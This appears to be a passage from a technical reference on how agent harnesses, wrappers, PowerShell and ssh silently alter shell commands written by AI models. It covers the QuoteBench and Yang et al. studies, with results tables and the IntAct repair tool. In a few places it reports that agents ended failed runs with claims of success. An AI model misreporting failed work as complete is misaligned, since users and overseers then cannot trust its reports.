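Reports of deleted drives rarely show whether the model wrote a bad command or another program damaged a good one, because hardly anyone recorded what each parser received. QuoteBench (Li et al., August 2026) separates the two causes by running the same model-written commands directly and then through one additional parser. If a command works when run directly but fails with the extra parser, the failure came from the parser and not from the model's command.

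### A task and a naive answer

QuoteBench has 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing a file, making a Git commit, renaming files in bulk and counting the lines that match a pattern. Each family has one harmless control task and three hostile ones, which involve the same operation but add quotation marks, dollar signs, line breaks or leading dashes to the text or file names. Li and colleagues chose the families after studying 86 incidents from their own sessions with coding agents and screening 412 public reports.

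The model has one attempt at each task and replies with a single Bash command. The command runs in a fresh folder, in a container without network access, for at most 15 seconds. A checker program then inspects what the command left behind, such as the exact bytes of a file, the arguments a program received or the Git history. Any command that produces the right state passes, but stray files count as a failure. To test the checkers, Li and colleagues spoiled correct results in 197 ways, for instance by changing one byte or adding a file, and the checkers rejected all of them.

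One task asks for a file called `out.txt` with exactly these two lines:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The naive answer puts the text between double quotes:

```
echo "back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%" > out.txt
```

Bash runs whatever is between backquotes as a command, so it inserts the current date. It also replaces `$(pwd)` with the path of the current folder. The quotation mark before `double` ends the string and the one after it begins another, so both disappear. The file then contains something like this, and Bash reports no error:

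```
back\slash and Fri Jul 31 09:00:00 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /work/task 100%
```

A correct answer uses single quotes. For each single quote in the text, it closes the string, adds an escaped quote and opens a new string:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

### What the additional parser does to a correct command

The unescaped wrapper from the first section, `bash -c "R"`, adds another parser, and R is now the model's reply. According to GNU's manual, a single quote between double quotes is an ordinary character, so the single quotes in the correct answer don't protect its text from the outer shell. The outer shell inserts the date and the folder's path and drops the quotation marks around `double`. The inner shell then writes the altered text to the file. Except for the time of day, the file matches the wrong one that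 the naive answer produced.

To survive the wrapper, the command needs five more backslashes:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and \`date\` here
'\''single'\'' \"double\" \$(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

The outer shell removes the five backslashes, and the inner shell receives the correct command. If this version runs without the wrapper, nothing removes them and they end up in the file. A command can work with or without the wrapper if it avoids the active characters, for example by giving `printf` their numeric codes, but few people would write it that way unless they had to.

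The wrapper can also break very simple commands. Take `echo "hello world" > out.txt`:

```
bash -c "echo "hello world" > out.txt"
```

The inner shell runs only `echo hello`, for the same reason that the commit message in the first section became `Replace`. It prints one word to the screen, creates no file and exits successfully.

### Two things varied separately

Li and colleagues independently varied the path the command took and what they told the model about that path. In one prompt, they told the model that Bash would receive its reply verbatim. In the other, they told it that its reply would go inside double quotes in an outer `bash -c` command. The prompts differ only in this description, and neither includes advice on quoting.

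Running each set of replies on each path gives four results. The first letter of each label stands for what the model was expecting and the second for what happened, with R for the direct ("raw") path and N for the path with the additional ("nested") parser. The counts are for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model:

| | Direct path | Additional parser |
|---|---|---|
| Model expects the direct path | RR: 53 of 56 | RN: 17 of 56 |
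| Model expects the additional parser | NR: 31 of 56 | NN: 51 of 56 |

The two results in each row come from the same replies, so the model's random variation can't explain the difference between them. The two results in each column come from different replies on the same path.

The table also separates two of the faults described in the first section. When a command succeeds in RR and fails in RN, the model followed the stated rules but the wrapper didn't, so the failure is a changed call as Yang and colleagues define it. A failure in NN is the model's own error, because the prompt described the path correctly.

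### Splitting the score

An ordinary benchmark describes the path truthfully and reports one score for it. If someone ran such a benchmark on both paths, they would compare NN with RR. For GPT-5.6-sol, the difference is only two tasks, and the additional parser seems almost harmless. Li and colleagues split this difference into two parts:

NN − RR = (RN − RR) + (NN − RN)

The first part, RN − RR, is the *damage*, or how much the score changes when the same commands go through the additional parser. The second, NN − RN, is the *compensation*, or how much the score changes when the model has information about the parser and writes new commands for it. The two RN terms cancel, so the equation holds for any numbers.

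GPT-5.6-sol passes 94.6% of the tasks in RR, 30.4% in RN and 91.1% in NN. In percentage points, where one task is worth about 1.8:

−3.6 = −64.3 + 60.7

The parser broke 36 more tasks than it fixed, and the model's new commands recovered 34. The overall difference is small because these two large effects nearly cancel. If a harness added the same parser without telling the model, the score would be 30.4%, which can't be inferred from either of the ordinary scores.

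Only the damage measures the effect of the path alone. The compensation compares two separate replies to each task, so chance can affect it. To check this, Li and colleagues collected two more sets of replies. The damage varied by at most 7.1 points for any model and the compensation by at most 12.5, and the compensation never changed sign.

### Results for eight models

The main comparison covers eight models, which Li and colleagues queried on 31 July 2026 without choosing how much each should reason before answering. The first four columns of numbers give the tasks passed out of 56, and the last two are in percentage points:

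| Model | RR | RN | NR | NN | Damage | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 | 17 | 31 | 51 | −64.3 | +60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 16 | 28 | 50 | −71.4 | +60.7 |
| Opus-5 | 54 | 17 | 24 | 50 | −66.1 | +58.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 55 | 14 | 19 | 45 | −73.2 | +55.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 54 | 16 | 38 | 33 | −67.9 | +30.4 |
| Opus-4.8 | 51 | 15 | 35 | 32 | −64.3 | +30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 17 | 47 | 17 | −55.4 | 0.0 |
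| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 44 | 11 | 45 | 8 | −58.9 | −5.4 |

The additional parser lowered every model's score by between 55.4 and 73.2 points. Of the 448 commands (eight models with 56 tasks each), 415 worked when run directly, and only 123 of those still worked through the wrapper. Scores on the control tasks also fell, by between 28.6 and 57.1 points, because models use double quotes and dollar signs even when the text itself is harmless.

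The strongest models were no better protected against the extra parser than the weakest. GPT-5.5 passed every task when its commands ran directly, while Qwen3.5-27B missed eight, but Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better than GPT-5.5 through the wrapper. This makes sense because a command written correctly for one parser would not normally include escapes for a second.

### When the model knows about the parser

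Once the prompt described the wrapper, six of the eight models recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points. Of the other two, Qwen3.5-27B scored the same as before and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored slightly worse.

The NR column suggests that six of the models improved because they rewrote their commands for the wrapper. Without the wrapper, those commands scored between 28.6 and 64.3 points lower than the same models' ordinary ones, because the extra backslashes became part of the data, as in the `out.txt` example. The two models that didn't improve had evidently not adapted their commands to the wrapper, since their new commands worked almost as well without it as their old ones.

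A further test shows that the better models fitted their escaping to the wrapper described to them, rather than just adding backslashes as a precaution. Li and colleagues told the models about either a double-quote wrapper or a single-quote one, then ran every reply through both. GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 tasks with the single-quote wrapper when told about that one, but only 10 with the double-quote wrapper. When told about the double-quote wrapper, it passed 54 tasks with that one and 7 with the other. A wrong description would therefore have been about as harmful as none.

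Knowing about the parser helped most when the vulnerable characters were visible in the task. Scores rose by an average of 50.0 points on tasks that involved writing JSON and 46.9 on replacements with `sed`, a text-editing program. They rose by only 15.6 points on counting lines with `grep` and 18.8 on handling awkward file names, and fell by 12.5 on finding files by pattern. One likely reason is that in these last three kinds of task, the vulnerable characters often belong to the command's own code. For example, a loop that renames files uses a variable such as `$f`, and unless the model escapes the dollar sign, the outer shell replaces `$f` before the loop begins.

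Explicit advice on escaping mattered less than one might expect. It changed the best models' scores by between −8.9 and +7.1 points. These models could already escape commands correctly and only needed to be told that there was another parser. The two weakest models gained 1.8 points each. The advice made the most difference for mid-scoring models, where Anthropic's Sonnet-4.6 gained 25.0 points.

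More reasoning similarly helped Opus-4.8 write commands for a wrapper it knew about. It passed 39.3% of the tasks at its lowest effort setting and 94.6% at its highest. But its ordinary commands worked through an unexpected wrapper about equally often at both settings, 28.6% and 30.4% of the time. At their best settings, GPT-5.5, Opus-5 and Fable-5 each passed all 56 tasks, which proves that every task is possible through the wrapper.

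Disclosure may not work as well elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tried it with three older models and several ways of starting a shell. On one PowerShell path, the number of test items passed fell from 104 to 85 out of 201, and on the others it changed little. The two results are compatible because none of the three models was near the top of the range that Li and colleagues tested, and PowerShell has different quoting rules. But together they mean that the 60-point gains are specific to particular models and one wrapper.

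### Which model comes first

The path can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.6-sol passed one task fewer than Gemini-3.5-Flash on the direct path, but 18 more with the wrapper when both models were told about it. Of the 28 model pairs, 26 had no tie on either path, and five of those 26 changed order. Only the pair above did so clearly, because the other four reversals each depend on a one-task margin on at least one path.

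In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already found larger disruptions when they replaced the whole harness. They made 9 comparisons, each testing two models in two harnesses, and the models' order changed in 6. But a harness also determines what a model sees and when it tries again, so these reversals can't be attributed to any one part. QuoteBench changes much less, which makes it possible to isolate the cause, although the practical effect in its results is small. Someone who chose GPT-5.5 for its perfect direct score would get 50 correct tasks through the wrapper, compared with 51 for the best available choice.

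### The same commands over ssh

A wrapper that pastes text without escaping it might seem too careless to be realistic. But `ssh` produces the same sequence of parses when a program puts a command between double quotes after the machine's name:

```
ssh localhost "R"
```

The local shell parses the double-quoted text first. According to Arch Linux's *shell-quote*, the user's shell on the server, run with the option `-c`, then parses it again, as the inner shell does in QuoteBench's wrapper.

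Li and colleagues ran all 448 ordinary commands this way, through a real `ssh` server in the same container. Seven of the eight models lost exactly as many points as they had with the wrapper, and Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 71.4 points instead of 73.2, a difference of one task. The researchers also ran the commands that six of the models had written for the wrapper. Five of these models recovered exactly as many points over `ssh` as with the wrapper, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 1.8 points instead of 5.4.

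This confirms that the wrapper behaves like a real remote command, at least when both machines use the same shell. It doesn't show how well models do when they write the `ssh` command themselves, since they would then know about the second parser. The result applies when a harness, script or build system adds the `ssh` part afterwards. Five of the 17 relevant public reports that Li and colleagues found in their search involved a second parser of some kind.

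### Failures that look like successes

A program normally returns exit code zero to report success, so an agent may take a zero as proof that its command worked. In a separate part of the study, without the additional parser, Li and colleagues counted how often this would be wrong. Six models wrote commands either as plain text or through their provider's own shell tool, and each set ran with both the Linux and the macOS versions of the standard utilities. In each of the four combinations, between 116 and 222 of 4,368 runs failed, and 23.4% to 47.0% of those failures exited with zero but left the wrong files or data behind.

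These figures are for commands that ran directly, so they don't measure the share of silent failures that the wrapper causes. But the wrapper can cause them, as two of the examples above show. The date in `out.txt` and the missing `hello world` file both come with an exit code of zero. A benchmark that relied on exit codes would count both as passes, so QuoteBench checks the final state.

Inspecting the command beforehand doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues ran ShellCheck, which now warns about Bumblebee's stray space, on the models' replies. It flagged 34.6% of the commands that only the additional parser broke, and 11.4% of those that survived it. It missed the rest of the broken commands because they were valid Bash. ShellCheck even recommends the fix for the iTunes bug, putting double quotes around variables, but double quotes are among the characters this wrapper mishandles.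 To find the fault, a checker would have to examine the line after the wrapper pastes the command into it.

### Two repairs with the same result

Li and colleagues then ran the 448 ordinary commands through two repaired versions of the path. In the first, the wrapper escapes the command before inserting it. Python has a standard function for this, `shlex.quote`. A copy of its documentation at Chromium describes the result as a string that a shell will read as a single word. For the short example above, the line becomes:

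```
bash -c 'echo "hello world" > out.txt'
```

The outer shell removes the single quotes and passes everything between them to the inner shell unchanged. If the command contains single quotes, the function escapes them. The outer shell still parses the line, but it undoes only the escaping that the function added.

In the second version, the harness saves the command in a temporary file and runs the file with Bash. The line that starts Bash contains only the file's name, so no outer parser reads the command.

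Both versions gave the same outcome as the direct path for all 448 commands. The 292 commands that the wrapper had broken worked again, and the 33 that had failed on the direct path still failed. The temporary file also reproduced the direct result in another 126 cases, which used three models and 42 tasks that Li and colleagues had kept private.

The 33 remaining failures are evidence that the repairs did not help in some other way, such as by making the environment more forgiving. If they had, a few of the 33 would probably have started to work. The first repair also rules out the number of shells as the cause, because the command still passes through two. The damage came from pasting the text into a new context without escaping it for that context, which is the same mistake as putting a name into an SQL query without doubling the apostrophe.

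None of this is surprising once the inner shell receives the original text, and Li and colleagues themselves call the fixes trivial. They present the measurement as their contribution, since a score alone can't tell anyone whether a path needs fixing. Both repairs also depend on someone who controls the wrapper. A model can't apply them to a wrapper it has no information about, and a harness may not know that a later program will add one. (Li and colleagues also replayed the commands through JSON and ran a small pilot with structured operations, which the section on structured tool calls covers.)

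### What the benchmark leaves out

The loss of 55 to 73 points in QuoteBench measures the effect of one specific harness mistake, so it is a poor guide to the average harness or to how often agents' commands break. The benchmark deliberately uses tasks with difficult characters and omits the escaping. Many harnesses don't use such a wrapper. Yang and colleagues examined 4,012 shell calls on Linux from nine developers using Codex and Claude Code, which pass the command to Bash as a single argument, and every command arrived as written.

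The benchmark also covers only Bash, so it has no direct bearing on the Windows deletions in the previous section. Its temporary-file test can miss damage on Windows because the file bypasses only the wrapper, and the shell still has to hand the arguments to a program. When Yang and colleagues applied the test to Windows failures that the path had caused, it detected all 20 that occurred only in the wrapper and none of the 48 that occurred only in the hand-over. On a third path, where both steps did damage, it detected 31 of 69.

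Each model had only one attempt at each task, whereas a working agent can read an error message and try again. Retrying would take extra steps and probably fix some of the failures, but an agent has little reason to retry a command that appears to have succeeded.

The 14 families were chosen deliberately, so the study's statistical tests describe variation among these families, not among the commands that agents write in practice. However, results on 42 hostile tasks that were never published are good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the published texts. On these tasks, GPT-5.6-sol fell from 92.9% to 19.0% when its commands went through the unexpected parser, and reached 97.6% when it had information about the parser. Opus-4.8 fell from 92.9% to 16.7% and recovered only to 42.9% with that information.

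All the models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced several of them. The compensation figures will probably go out of date first, because they improved with both stronger models and more reasoning. The damage figures may last longer. Across the seven models that Li and colleagues tested at several effort settings, between 19.6% and 33.9% of tasks survived the unexpected parser, with no steady improvement as effort increased. A newer model that writes perfect commands for the direct path will still use double quotes and dollar signs, and a wrapper that doesn't escape them will still change them.

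## A field study of which step changed the agent's command

QuoteBench passed commands through one known parser and measured the harm. In ordinary work, nobody knows beforehand which step will change a command, or whether any will. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of where such changes happen in practice. Their main data are 47,828 shell calls from 261 Windows sessions, in which six developers at one company used coding agents in their work. The researchers replayed the calls at risk, looked for the step that had changed each damaged one, and built a tool to repair it.

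### A definition and a formula

The property they test for is *intent-execution correspondence*, which is the absence of intent loss. Write a(c) for the intended action of a call c and r(c) for the action that the receiving program executes. Then c is a changed call if

r(c) ≠ a(c)

This doesn't locate the change, so they also check what each of the five hops received. If rᵢ(c) is the action that the receiver at hop i would carry out, given the text that reached it, the *first divergence* is the hop

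min { i : rᵢ(c) ≠ a(c) }

Suppose PowerShell drops the quotation marks from a commit message while passing it to Git. The wrapper and PowerShell's own parser still had the right command, so the first three hops match a(c). The fourth hop, the process interface, does not match, so the formula identifies it as the step that changed the command. Git's parser also receives the wrong message but parses it correctly.

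The formula identifies only one hop, and damage there can hide damage at later hops. Someone who repairs that hop may therefore have to run the test again.

The four mechanisms from the start of this reference each need only a short command to set them off:

| Mechanism | The agent writes | Received by | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote consumption | `'{"key": "value"}'` as an argument | Windows PowerShell 5.1 | The program gets `{key: value}`, which isn't valid JSON |
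| Re-expansion | `grep "!x" notes.txt` | An interactive Bash | Bash looks for an earlier command beginning with `x` and, if there is none, drops the line |
| Truncation | `python -c "`, with the program on the next lines | `cmd.exe` | Python gets an empty program and exits with success |
| Arity change | `adduser --team "" --name Ana` | Windows PowerShell 5.1 | The empty argument disappears, so the program takes `--name` as the team |

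### Seeing what a hop received

A record of an agent's session normally contains the call and its result, but nothing from the hops in between. Rerunning the old commands to recover that information would be risky because some delete files or publish code. Yang and colleagues instead replay each call up to the hop being examined, where they replace the receiver with a harmless stand-in, which they call a *witness*, that records what arrives.

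The witness differs by hop. For Bash, an environment variable makes the shell run the witness instead of the command, and the exit code confirms that it did. This takes about a tenth of a second per call. PowerShell has a parser that can read a script without executing it. At the process interface, a small probe program records its argument array, or a stub replaces the program the agent tried to start. None of these methods adds anything to the command's text, because a longer or differently quoted command might change in ways the original didn't.

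The next step is to decide whether a difference in the text matters. Take a wrapper that turns each pair of backslashes into one:

| Sent | Received | Bash prints before and after |
|---|---|---|
| `echo "C:\\new"` | `echo "C:\new"` | `C:\new` and `C:\new` |
| `echo 'C:\\new'` | `echo 'C:\new'` | `C:\\new` and `C:\new` |

Both commands lost a character, but only the second became a different action. A command can also fail even when its text arrives unchanged. The coding agent Aider asks its model for Bash commands but passes them to `/bin/sh`, which on some Linux systems is dash, a smaller shell. If the model writes `set -o pipefail`, dash receives the line intact and stops with an error because it doesn't have that option.

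A string comparison gets both cases wrong, so Yang and colleagues run the two texts through the receiver's own parser and compare the results. That parser would be hard to imitate correctly. Microsoft explains that PowerShell, for instance, first tries to read its input as an expression, then switches to different rules when it meets a command. It therefore evaluates `2+2` on its own as a sum but treats the `2+2` in `echo 2+2` as text.

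Two people judged 120 pairs of sent and received commands without seeing the method's results. They agreed on 115 pairs, and the method's results matched their judgments on all 115. String comparison flagged a change in 15 of the 35 pairs where both commands had the same effect.

To test whether the formula identifies the right hop, the researchers also deliberately broke a working path. They combined seven faults with 24 difficult texts, for 168 trials. In 30 trials the target received something different, and the first divergence was always at the faulty hop. In the other 138, the method reported nothing. This is a good result, but it covers only known faults.

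### The developers' Windows sessions

About a quarter of the recorded calls, 11,982, contained code, escape sequences or long text. Yang and colleagues call these *exposed*, and 1,199 of them changed:

| Launch | Exposed calls | Changed calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Codex, PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
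| All | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

If all the unexposed calls arrived intact, about 2.5% of the developers' shell calls ran as something other than what the agent wrote.

Claude Code's Bash commands go to Git Bash, a version of the shell that comes with Git for Windows. The wrapper merges pairs of backslashes and cuts off long commands. Changes occurred in 67.0% of the exposed calls with a pair of backslashes and in every call of 8,000 characters or more.

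The two faults look very different to the agent. All 11 of the cut commands that ran in this replayed set failed with an error. Of the 663 that ran with merged backslashes, 535 gave no sign of trouble, which is the study's figure of 80.7% silent changes. (IntAct, the repair tool, had delivered 227 of the remaining calls safely, and someone had rejected one at the approval prompt.) A silent case could look like this:

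```
python -c 'print("C:\\new")'
```

The single quotes keep the program intact in Bash, and Python prints `C:\new`. If the wrapper removes one backslash first, Python prints a line break in place of `\n` without reporting an error.

Of the 39 sessions with an exposed Bash call, 30 had at least one changed call, so the changes weren't confined to a few sessions. But the 12.0% figure comes from a small sample at one company, and a developer who rarely handles backslashes or long scripts would see far fewer changes.

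Claude Code has also changed since then. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a version, first seen on 3 December, in which long Bash commands on Windows are either delivered in full or refused, for customers on the Pro and Max plans. The entry doesn't mention merged backslashes. Anthropic had already made it possible in the spring to run Claude Code on Windows without Git Bash, in which case this wrapper isn't used.

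In the PowerShell launches, the script reached PowerShell intact, but its arguments changed when PowerShell started another program. Of the 297 changed calls, 196 lost a double quote inside a value and 127 delivered a different number of arguments; some did both. These launches used Windows PowerShell 5.1. As an earlier section explained, versions since 7.3 preserve the quotation marks for most programs. The rate also varied by developer. Two developers outside the company had the same kinds of change at the same step, but only in 5 of 605 exposed calls for one and 2 of 52 for the other.

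### Ten harnesses on two systems

To see how common such faults are, Yang and colleagues examined ten harnesses, and all ten changed at least one call somewhere. On Windows, Qwen Code starts commands through `cmd.exe`, and 30 of 31 multi-line commands ran as an empty program. OpenCode changed 12 of 99 calls. Aider changed 4 of 20 test texts, and Gemini CLI and DeepSeek Harness 2 each. The texts were full of quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks, so these numbers aren't rates for everyday work. More worrying is that every text a harness changed came back as a success. (The researchers also tested MCP servers, which the next section covers.)

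On Linux, by contrast, every command that a harness passed to Bash as one argument arrived as written, because nothing handles the text before Bash does. This held for 1,779 calls by four harnesses, the 4,012 developers' calls mentioned in the last section, and 161,214 further calls by Codex.

Other harnesses do something to the command first. Yang and colleagues took five collections of commands and counted how many changed under each treatment, with no model involved:

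| What happens to the command | Silent changes | Changes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to `bash -c` or `bash -lc` as an argument | 0 | 0 |
| Typed into an interactive Bash (Terminus-2) | 4 | 3 |
| Split up and rejoined with semicolons (SWE-ReX) | 12 | 1 |
| Escaped again (OpenHands) | 29 | 5 |
| Parsed by dash instead of Bash | 45 | 27 |

The OpenHands row seems to conflict with the QuoteBench paper, which describes OpenHands as starting programs without a shell. OpenHands may have more than one way of running commands.

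When a command is typed, history expansion can replace an exclamation mark and the text after it with text from an old command, and completion makes a tab in a script disappear or turn into something else. For a larger test, the researchers typed each of a set of programs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long agent tasks, after `python3 -c`. This changed 1,113 of the 1,118 programs that contained an exclamation mark Bash could expand, and 2 of the 12,030 that contained neither such a mark nor a tab.

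Some published benchmark runs have the same fault. In 4,434 leaderboard trials of Terminus-2 and a related harness, 245 batches of keystrokes contained a tab or an expandable exclamation mark, and 186 of those changed when the researchers typed them again. The changed batches came from 137 of the 4,356 scored trials, or about 3%, though they didn't necessarily alter the scores. A wider search found "event not found", Bash's error message for a failed history recall, in 1,532 of 113,674 public runs by harnesses that type their commands and in none of 90,036 runs by harnesses that don't.

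How a command is launched matters more than the operating system. Claude Code changed 12.0% of its exposed Bash calls on Windows and none on Linux, where the same kind of command goes straight to the shell.

### Errors that blame the agent's text

Changes that do cause an error can mislead the agent in a different way, because the error makes it look as though the model wrote bad syntax. Of the 47,828 calls, 709 returned a message about parsing or quoting, and 426 of these were syntax errors from Bash or Python. Yang and colleagues attribute only 84 of the 426 to bad syntax from the model, and 36 to a further parser nested inside the command. The other 306 commands were valid when they left the model, but the wrapper then broke them. It cut 253, merged backslashes in 46 and left a quotation mark open in 7.

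These 306 failures also show that the earlier rates are too low. The replay used the shortest wrapper the harness generates, but the wrapper in the actual session was often longer, which left less room for the command. In 231 of the 306 cases, only the longer wrapper damaged the command, so the call had been counted as intact in the replay.

In every case the agent received the error as a fault in its own text. It got past 162 of the failures by retrying, which took two to eight steps. It gave up on 30 after retrying and never retried 114. Each eventual success used 3.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as one clean request.

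Users had noticed the pattern before anyone measured it. In *Commands failing due to truncated start*, someone running Cursor with Git Bash in early 2025 reported that 10% to 50% of commands lost their first few characters. The user said the agent didn't realise why the commands failed and went off track trying other approaches. The percentage is only that user's impression, and the cause may have been different.

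Yang and colleagues reproduced such a detour with 15 models. Each had to repair a program and run its test file, which was called `test_app (v2) & more.py`. The harness pasted the model's command after `powershell.exe -Command`, an arrangement that the study calls the *appended launch*:

1. The model passes `"test_app (v2) & more.py"` to the test program. This is valid PowerShell.
2. The harness appends the command to the line that starts PowerShell.
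3. The quotation marks disappear when `powershell.exe` splits that line into arguments.
4. PowerShell finds a bare `&`, which it doesn't allow there, and stops with an error.

Thirteen of the models quoted the name correctly on their first attempt. The other two left it unquoted, which was their own mistake. All 45 runs failed at the first command and took two to seven steps in total. The models used a median of 1.8 times as many tokens as on Linux. The error message gives a model good reason to rewrite a command that needed no rewriting, and it contains no reference to the launch.

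Here the agent detected that something had gone wrong. It often didn't in the commit task from the start of this reference, where only 1 of 39 runs recorded the intended message and 19 of the failed runs ended with a report of success.

### The effect on scores

For a broader test, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from the changes they had observed. It includes 67 pairs of tasks, ten multi-line programs and 135 *chains*, which are questions that take three to seven tool calls to answer. The two tasks in a pair need the same tool calls. They differ in one piece of text and the data built from it, and only one task's version triggers a change. Checker programs judge each paired task by what it leaves behind. The researchers tested four models: qwen3-coder-plus and three older open ones, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Hermes-3, which is based on Llama 3.1.

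With only a shell, the models passed 4 to 11 of the 67 risky tasks on the appended launch. On a control path that delivers commands to Git Bash in a file, they passed 38 to 46. No model passed any of the multi-line programs on the appended launch.

Across all paths, the agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) as completed. That count covers both the risky tasks and the multi-line programs, and it includes failures that the models caused themselves, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changed calls. Current models may also check their work more carefully than these did. Still, an agent that sees no error has little evidence of a failure unless it inspects the result.

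Changed calls can also affect a comparison between models, but in the study's main example they accounted for only a few chains. Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more chains than Hermes-3 when the models sent JSON directly to the tools. On the two PowerShell launches it answered 2 and 3 fewer, and after the repair it answered 5 and 4 more. Its lead was also about that small on the control path, which changes no calls, so most of the lead had disappeared once the models had to write shell commands. This weakens Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the path removes a model's lead.

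A harness can damage the user's instruction as well as the agent's commands. The researchers took 46 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, and passed the instructions to Qwen Code on Windows as a command-line argument. `cmd.exe` would cut 33 of them at the first line break, 3 would lose all their double quotes, and 5 were too long for `cmd.exe` to accept. All 46 arrived intact when passed in a file. When the researchers ran ten of the tasks with the agent, every run with the instruction as an argument scored zero. With a file, Qwen Code passed 6 of 30 runs on Windows, almost the same as its 7 of 30 on Linux. Someone who saw only the scores from the argument runs would have concluded that the agent couldn't work on Windows.

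### Who gets the blame

People who study failed agent runs often ask another language model to read the record and find the mistake. Yang and colleagues tried three published versions of this method, all from the Who&When project, on failures from the developers' sessions. Two people first labelled 117 failures by hand and agreed on 102. The path was at fault in 56 of these and not in the other 46.

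| Method | Path blamed correctly (of 56) | Path blamed wrongly (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole record at once | 0 | 0 |
| Model goes through it step by step | 29 | 20 |
| Model narrows it down by halves | 25 | 20 |
| First divergence, with witnesses | 54 | 1 |

The judge that read everything at once named the agent's model as the cause in 97 of the 102 cases. The other two judges named the path about as often when it was not the cause as when it was, so their verdicts carried almost no information.

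The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, which used Qwen2.5-72B, an old model by now. A newer one might recognise a typical Windows quoting fault. But the main handicap was the record, which contains a valid command and an error message that attributes the failure to that command. The record does not show what the shell received, so even a better judge would have to guess, although it could do so more accurately.

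The better figure for the path's share of failures is 306 of the 426 syntax errors, though it leaves out silent changes and other kinds of failure. The researchers drew the sample of 102 separately from each group of verdicts their own method had given, to test those verdicts, so the 56 of 102 doesn't measure the path's share of all failures either.

### IntAct

The repair tool, IntAct, starts from the first divergence. It either delivers the call in a form that the named hop can't alter or refuses to run it. The form depends on the hop:

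- For Claude Code's Bash wrapper, it puts the command in a file and sends a short line that makes Bash read the file.
- For the appended launch, it uses PowerShell's `-EncodedCommand` option, which takes the script as a string of letters, digits and a few harmless symbols.
- When PowerShell 5.1 starts another program, it escapes each argument to suit the old hand-over rules.
- Before typing into an interactive Bash, it turns off history expansion and completion.
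- It refuses multi-line commands for `cmd.exe`, since no form of them would survive.

A refusal message identifies what the tool didn't run, so the agent doesn't mistake the refusal for a success. Claude Code still applies the permission rules to the original command, not to the short line that replaces it. Otherwise, a rule that blocks `rm -rf` would be checked only against a request to read a file.

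To measure the repair on its own, Yang and colleagues took benchmark pairs in which the model had passed the harmless task and failed the risky one. They ran exactly the same recorded actions again with the path repaired:

| Launch | Failed pairs with a changed call | Passed after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Bash | 22 | 20 |
| PowerShell, script as one argument | 70 | 48 |
| PowerShell, appended | 81 | 69 |
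| Total | 173 | 137 (79.2%) |

None of the 187 failed pairs without a changed call passed after the same repair, so the repair wasn't helping by making the tasks easier. The 33 leftover failures supported the same conclusion about QuoteBench's two repairs. Of the 36 pairs with a changed call that still failed, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed. In another 12, the agent had already given up after a misleading error, so the recording contained no correct action to repeat. The other 2 used constructs that IntAct can't handle.

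The appended launch also shows how one fault can hide another. Repairing only the hand-over to the target program rescued none of the 69 pairs, and repairing only the wrapper rescued 31. The other 38, or 55.1%, needed both repairs. A developer who fixed only the wrapper could easily have blamed the model for the commands that still failed.

The gains were smaller when the models worked live and could choose their own next steps. These are combined results for the three older open models, with one attempt at each task:

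| Launch and tasks | Passed without IntAct | Passed with IntAct |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, one argument: paired tasks (201) | 104 | 129 |
| PowerShell, one argument: chains (405) | 35 | 74 |
| PowerShell, appended: paired tasks (201) | 26 | 127 |
| PowerShell, appended: chains (405) | 9 | 74 |
| Claude Code's Bash: paired tasks (201) | 109 | 125 |
| Bash on Linux, typed: paired tasks (90) | 74 | 86 |

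Even with the path repaired, these models answered fewer than a fifth of the chains, so most of their failures had other causes. A stronger model would probably gain a different amount from the repair. It might gain less because it could work around more of the changes itself, or more because more of its commands would be correct before the path changed them.

Giving an agent the evidence did not replace the repair. In one variant, the tool's result included the call as sent, the call as received and the name of the hop responsible. On the one-argument launch, the two Qwen2.5 models then answered 7 and 12 of their 135 chains, no significant improvement on having no evidence at all. Knowing where a quotation mark disappeared doesn't tell a model how to write one that survives. (The results for other remedies differ partly from QuoteBench's, and a later section compares them.)

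Yang and colleagues have a stake in IntAct because they deploy it in a commercial product. They also designed the benchmark and defined what counts as a changed call, and IntAct's score depends on both. The human labels and unchanged control pairs partly protect against bias, as does IntAct's record in use. During the last three weeks of the developers' sessions, the Claude Code version rerouted 3,577 commands through a file, adding about 4 milliseconds to each. These included all 227 commands that would otherwise have changed, but more than 3,300 would have arrived intact anyway.

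## Structured tool calls, typed operations and JSON payloads

IntAct repairs the path a shell command takes. An agent can instead fill in separate fields, which a program can pass straight to a function. This removes some parsers from the path, but how many depends on what the program does with each field, which the agent usually can't see.

### What a schema checks

A developer describes a tool to a model with a *schema*, which lists the fields of a call and the type of each. These calls to two possible tools both make the commit from the first section:

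```
{"command": "git commit -m \"Replace \\\"\\$HOME\\\" with C:\\\\new\""}
{"message": "Replace \"$HOME\" with C:\\new"}
```

Both are structured tool calls with a single text field, and both would pass a schema check. The first tool passes its field to a shell. The second could be a *typed API*, in which each argument has a declared type and goes to a function without passing through a command string, but only if the program behind it gives Git the message as one item of an argument array. The model then has to escape only for JSON, so each inner quotation mark needs one backslash instead of three, and the dollar sign needs none.

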